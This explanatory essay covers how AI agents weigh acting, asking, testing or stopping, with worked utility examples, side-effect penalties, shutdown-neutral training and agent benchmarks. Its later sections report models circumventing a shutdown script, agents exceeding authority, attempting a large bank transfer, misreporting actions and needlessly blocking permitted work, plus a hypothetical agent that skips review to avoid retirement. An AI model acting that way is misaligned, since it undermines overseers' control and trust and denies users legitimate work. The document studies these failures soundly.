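The agent can make the change at once. It can ask a reviewer, who catches 90% of faults, and lose 1 unit of utility for the reviewer's time. It can test the change on a copy of the database, which reveals 99% of faults, and lose 3 units. Or it can do nothing, let the disk fill, and lose 2 units. If the agent learns of a fault, it drops the change, which counts as 0.

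| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 400 | −10.5 |
| Ask the reviewer | 9.5 − 0.005 × 400 − 1 | 6.5 |
| Test on a copy | 9.5 − 0.0005 × 400 − 3 | 6.3 |
| Do nothing | −2 | −2 |

Acting at once is the worst choice, even though the change would work 19 times out of 20. The reviewer is slightly better than the test, but small changes in the numbers reverse that order, and larger ones make it best to act without any check. Each row of the next table changes only one number.

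| Change | Best choice |
|---|---|
| A fault costs less than about 22 | Act at once |
| A fault costs more than about 444 | Test |
| The chance of a fault is below about 0.3% | Act at once |
| The chance of a fault is between about 5.6% and 64% | Test |
| The reviewer catches fewer than 89% of faults | Test |
| The reviewer also rejects more than about 2% of good changes | Test |
| The reviewer's time costs more than 1.2 | Test |

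A more accurate test would hardly help. Even one that caught every fault would be worth only 9.5 − 3 = 6.5, the same as using the reviewer, so an engineer who wants the agent to test more often should reduce the resources testing takes. Using both checks would be worth about 5.5, because the second would have few faults left to find.

In an emergency, acting at once can be the least bad choice. If the disk would fill before either check finished, and a full disk were worth −20 instead of −2, acting at once would still be worth −10.5, compared with −13.5 for asking, −13.7 for testing and −20 for doing nothing.

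The agent also has to estimate the chance of a fault correctly. If it estimated 0.2% when the true chance was 5%, it would see no reason to ask anyone and would lose 10.5 on average each time.

### When stopping is dangerous

The penalty for doing nothing is only 2 in this example, but doing nothing can be dangerous elsewhere, even though designers often assume it is safe for an agent in doubt. A driverless car whose cameras fail can brake on a quiet street, but if it stops in the fast lane of a motorway, the next car may hit it. To stop safely, it has to reach the hard shoulder, which takes working steering, some view of the road and several more decisions. Its designers have to prepare for that before anything goes wrong.

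Stopping can also do harm when an agent is halfway through a plan. If the database agent stops in the middle of its change, half the records may be in a format that the company's other programs can't read. Many databases let a program group its steps so that either all of them take effect or none do, and the agent can then stop at any point without harm. Most actions outside databases can't be grouped this way. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that a traveller had asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. The agents cancelled the flight, found no suitable seat, and left the traveller with no ticket. If they had looked for the seat first, they could have stopped with the original flight still booked.

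The assumption that inaction is safe also underlies a well-known method for making agents cautious, which penalises side effects. The agent maximises

**task reward − λD**

where D measures how different the world is from how it would have been if the agent had done nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The designers then don't have to list everything the agent must not break. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed basing D on the situations that the agent could no longer bring about. Breaking a vase would count heavily, because nothing restores it, while moving a chair would hardly count. In 2020, Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed using the change in the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. That version penalises gains in power as well as losses, so it would discourage the theorem prover from doubling its machines.

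How well the penalty works depends on the comparison with inaction. Suppose a sound change to the database has a D of 3. The change is then worth 10 − 3λ, while letting the disk fill is worth −2 and incurs no penalty. If λ is above 4, the agent won't make the change even when it is certain to work.

The comparison can also reward pointless damage. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. Once the agent has its reward, it may put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Measuring D at each step, against what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, removes this incentive. But a car that does nothing on a bend crashes, so by that measure steering around the bend is a large side effect. Comparing each act with a safe fallback, such as pulling over, would make more sense,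 but the designers would have to specify a safe fallback for each situation.

### Asking before doing what cannot be undone

An agent can learn from a person what is safe, rather than assume that doing nothing is safe. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, describes an idealised agent that does this. The agent keeps a set of its most probable models of the world and judges each policy by its worst expected result in any of them. An agent this pessimistic would rarely try anything new, so it sometimes lets a mentor act in its place and learns from what happens.

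Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent with a broad enough set of models will very probably never cause a kind of event that has not happened before. The agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, and it hands control to the mentor less and less often. No real computer could run this agent exactly.

Later researchers have studied agents that ask the mentor a limited number of questions. Small risks at each step add up, as they do over a long series of successors. For this reason, the agent in Plaut, Zhu and Russell's *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) maximises the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, instead of a sum of rewards. They prove that, in general, an agent that doesn't keep asking constantly is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually.

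They also find an exception when the mentor's way of acting is simple enough that an agent could learn it if mistakes did no lasting harm. In that case, the agent can learn it safely by asking for help. As the run gets longer, both the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps at which it asks for help fall towards zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) shows how demanding this standard is. The agent never observes how dangerous its acts are, and learns only what the mentor would have done, and only when it asks. Yet its total extra risk over the whole run has to shrink towards zero as the planned run gets longer. Most learning programs only need mistakes to become rarer over time, even if their total keeps growing. An agent that will manage a database for ten years therefore has to keep its total extra risk lower than one that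 will manage it for a week.

Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, this agent need not be uncertain about what people want, but it does need a competent mentor who answers in time for it to act. A database agent may have such a mentor, but a car at motorway speed can't wait for an answer. If the mentor is careless, the agent is guaranteed only to be nearly as safe as a careless person.

### Learning when to think

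An agent can think at almost any time because thinking needs nobody else, but it can also think too much. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2026) studies language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that play games by choosing one move after another. Under the paper's rule, an agent should make a new plan only if it expects to gain more from the plan than it loses by making it. The losses include computation, delay and the instability from constantly changing course.

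Researchers first told a large model to plan at fixed intervals in two games, one resembling Minecraft and the other a search through a network of linked points. The model did best when it planned every few moves, and worse when it planned before every move or never. In the network game, it also backtracked most often when it planned before every move. Telling a model to plan only when necessary did not work, because it usually ended up planning always or never.

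Paglieri and colleagues then trained a much smaller model in two stages. It first copied 1,024 recorded games in which a larger model had planned every 2 to 12 moves, then learned by trial and error, with a small penalty for each word of planning. The trained model scored slightly better than an untrained one almost nine times its size (0.387 against 0.379) while writing 85% less text. Without the copying stage, a model that could choose when to plan did worse than one that never planned.

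The penalty for planning discourages endless delay, as does London and Mohseni's fixed loss for each round of reflection. But the games pause while the model plans, so planning never makes it miss an opportunity.

*When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) does penalize delay. Its agent moves through mazes, pushes boxes and controls a robot arm, and it scores better the sooner it reaches its goal. At each decision, it can either react at once or search for a plan, which takes half a time step per planned move. It chooses based on how uncertain its quick reactions are. In continuous tasks, this uncertainty is measured by how much four separately trained neural networks disagree about the next move. In tasks with a fixed list of moves, it is measured by how evenly their combined prediction is spread over the list.

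The table shows the average time the agent needed for each task, including planning time. It compares this with the best fixed strategy, which was always to make plans of one particular length.

| Task | Agent that chooses when to plan | Best fixed strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 44.7 |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 25.1 | 27.2 |
| Robot arm | 12.2 | 30.0 |
| Maze | 19.3 | 24.5 |
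| Steering around obstacles | 39.6 | 41.2 |

Pushing boxes is the only task where the agent can make mistakes it can't undo, since a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there. The measure of uncertainty also matters most in this task. Without it, the agent's average time rises from 24.3 to 73.9.

When Labiosa and Hanna made planning slower, the agent more often reacted instead of planning, even in unfamiliar situations where its reactions were poor. This is the right response to a deadline, but it means an agent in a hurry will make more mistakes. The agent also planned with a perfect model of the world, and nothing moved while it planned. The results therefore suggest that an agent can learn when to think, but they don't show that it could do so safely in traffic, where other vehicles keep moving while it plans.

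An agent can also learn how long to wait before its next decision. *Learning When to Act* (Di Gioia, 2026) describes an agent that imagines several possible futures and acts sooner if they quickly diverge. In tests that were mostly simulations, it was 23% more efficient than an agent that acted at fixed intervals. A hibernating agent could schedule its periodic checks in a similar way, sleeping longer when the futures it imagines are all similar.

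### When a bad result ends the run

So far, the agent has counted the whole loss from a mistake, but an agent that people will switch off after a bad result may not count all of it. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a "survival bandit". In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards. In the survival version, it also has a budget that rises and falls with its rewards, and its run ends when the budget reaches zero.

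In one example, an assistant answers a user with limited patience. It can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give a very detailed one. If the user's patience runs out, the conversation ends, and the assistant can't lose more than the patience that was left. The last column shows how these options compare for an assistant with a budget of 10 and one reply left.

| Answer | Possible results | True average | Average as the assistant counts it |
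|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed | 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant chooses the very detailed answer, because a loss of 100 is no worse for it than a loss of 10. If its budget is low but it expects a long conversation, it keeps asking for more detail, since any other response might end the conversation. It reliably chooses the moderate answer, which is best for the user, only when its budget is large enough. An agent can therefore be reckless or timid in pursuing the same goal, depending on its remaining budget and how long it expects to continue.

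A larger penalty for the worst result would not help. If the user's anger counted as −1,000 instead of −100, the assistant would still lose only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues find that designers can instead raise the reward for the safe answer or make the assistant plan further ahead. Their results apply to agents that know all the probabilities and calculate perfectly.

The database agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the company will retire it if its total score falls to zero, it has 10 points left, and this is its last task. Acting at once is now worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9 to the agent, and asking the reviewer is worth about 8.5, so it skips the review, even though the company would still lose 400 if the change failed. If it had more tasks ahead and expected to earn more than about 12 points from them, it would ask.

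### Not minding when the run ends

The timid assistant accepts worse results to keep the conversation going. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) try to remove this kind of motive by training agents to be neutral about how long they run, in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. Such an agent prefers a good eight-step run to a bad one, but it chooses at random between a four-step run and an eight-step run, however good either is.

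In the experiment, agents move around a small grid and collect coins. A run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more, and the agent can reach the most valuable coin only in the longer run. An agent trained in the usual way learns to press the button almost every time.

To train a neutral agent, Thornley and colleagues have it play the same grid many times, and they multiply its reward in each round by

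**0.9^(N − (i − 1)/k)**

where i is the number of the round, N is how many earlier rounds had the same length as this one, and k is the number of possible lengths. Suppose the agent has chosen three long runs and one short one. In the fifth round, another long run earns 0.9 times the usual reward, and a short one earns about 1.11 times. The agent can't tell which round it is in, so it can't simply alternate. It does best by choosing the length at random and then collecting the most valuable coins it can in the time it has.

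On a neutrality scale where 1 means an even split between long and short runs, the neutral agents scored 0.99 and ordinary agents scored 0.20. The neutral agents collected 90% of the coin value available in the runs they chose, compared with 94% for ordinary agents, and learned about as quickly. But that percentage doesn't count the value they lose by choosing short runs. They take a coin worth 3 in long runs and one worth 2 in short runs, about 2.5 on average, while ordinary agents nearly always get the coin worth 3.

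Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance. Thornley and colleagues consider the loss small in their setting, but that setting is a small grid with three coins, which is too simple to show how much performance an agent doing complex work would lose.

They also have to argue that an agent that chooses at random how long to run in training would allow people to shut it down in real use, rather than choose at random whether to resist. Resisting usually takes some effort, and they expect a neutral agent not to spend effort on changing how long it runs. Otherwise it would be like a person who chooses to settle a question by tossing a coin and then makes an effort to bias the coin. They call this argument plausible but somewhat speculative.

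Neutrality would probably not stop the reckless assistant from taking risks. It takes them because it doesn't count losses beyond its budget, not because it prefers a longer conversation.

### What language-model agents do now

Researchers have begun to test whether agents built on language models refrain from acting when they should. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task but refuse or ask about the other, which is almost identical but has one flaw, such as a missing detail, conflicting records or a broken tool. An agent that always acted, or never acted, would get no pair entirely right.

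On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out, but only 59.1% of those where they should have held back. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both halves right in 59.5% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 did almost as well and was the only model that was better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). Gemini 3 Flash had the largest gap, with 43.6% for holding back and 91.7% for acting. Models also differed in caution when Stroganov let them edit their own instructions.

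The models were no more careful when a mistake would have consequences. They held back correctly on 58.5% of the flawed tasks that involved changing something, such as deleting a file, and on 61.8% of those that only involved writing a report. Three models tried to transfer $5,000,000, and failed only because the simulated bank account held too little money.

More observation would not have prevented most of these mistakes, because in 74% of the failures where the flaw came to light during the task, the agent had received the evidence and carried on. In 17.8% of the flawed tasks, the agent stopped without doing harm but never told the user that anything was wrong, and in 2.6% it acted and then said that it had not.

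*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) uses 156 short scenarios to study both needless stopping and reckless acting. In one of them, a user asks an agent to clean up a downloads folder. The agent can reasonably move a picture to the bin, where the user can recover it for 30 days, but not delete it permanently. Three computer-science students labelled each scenario, and Pochampally compared ten models with the majority view.

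The models acted in 20% to 59% of the cases where the students would have asked or refused, and held back in 19% to 29% of the cases where the students would have acted. These figures are rough because the students were unanimous on only about half the scenarios.

How much each kind of error matters depends on the task. In the database example, asking needlessly loses 1, while acting when the agent should have asked loses 17 on average. In Pochampally's test, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite acted recklessly least often, in 20% of the relevant cases, and held back needlessly in 29%. If a reckless act is more than about three times as bad as a needless question, an agent that always asked would do better than this model. But the people it asked would soon have too many requests to check properly. If the database reviewer began to miss more than 11% of faults, the agent should test instead.

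Pochampally's figures may also make the models look more careful than they are, because the models were only judging acts that someone else had proposed. When they had to do 48 of the same tasks themselves, every model asked less often. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of cases when judging and 4.2% when acting. The cause of the drop is unclear because Pochampally changed several things between the two tests, including whether the model saw a proposed act and whether anyone mentioned permission. Even when the models only had to judge, putting the same question differently changed how often one of them chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points.

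Results from other tests differ on which error is more common. In one test that Pochampally describes, four models exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so less often if they had asked the user first. In another test, models judging a proposed action blocked permitted work far more often than they allowed unsafe work.

Clear rules help a great deal. When Pochampally gave three of the models written policies that settled what to do, they decided correctly at least 97% of the time, and all six of their mistakes were unnecessary questions. A company could therefore write a rule requiring its agent to ask before any change it cannot reverse, instead of relying on the agent to weigh the risk. Somebody still has to work out which changes are irreversible, and a written rule will not cover every case.

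Clear instructions also affect whether models stop when told to. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through math problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the script and kept working in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutting down took priority over everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind later told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, and none resisted.
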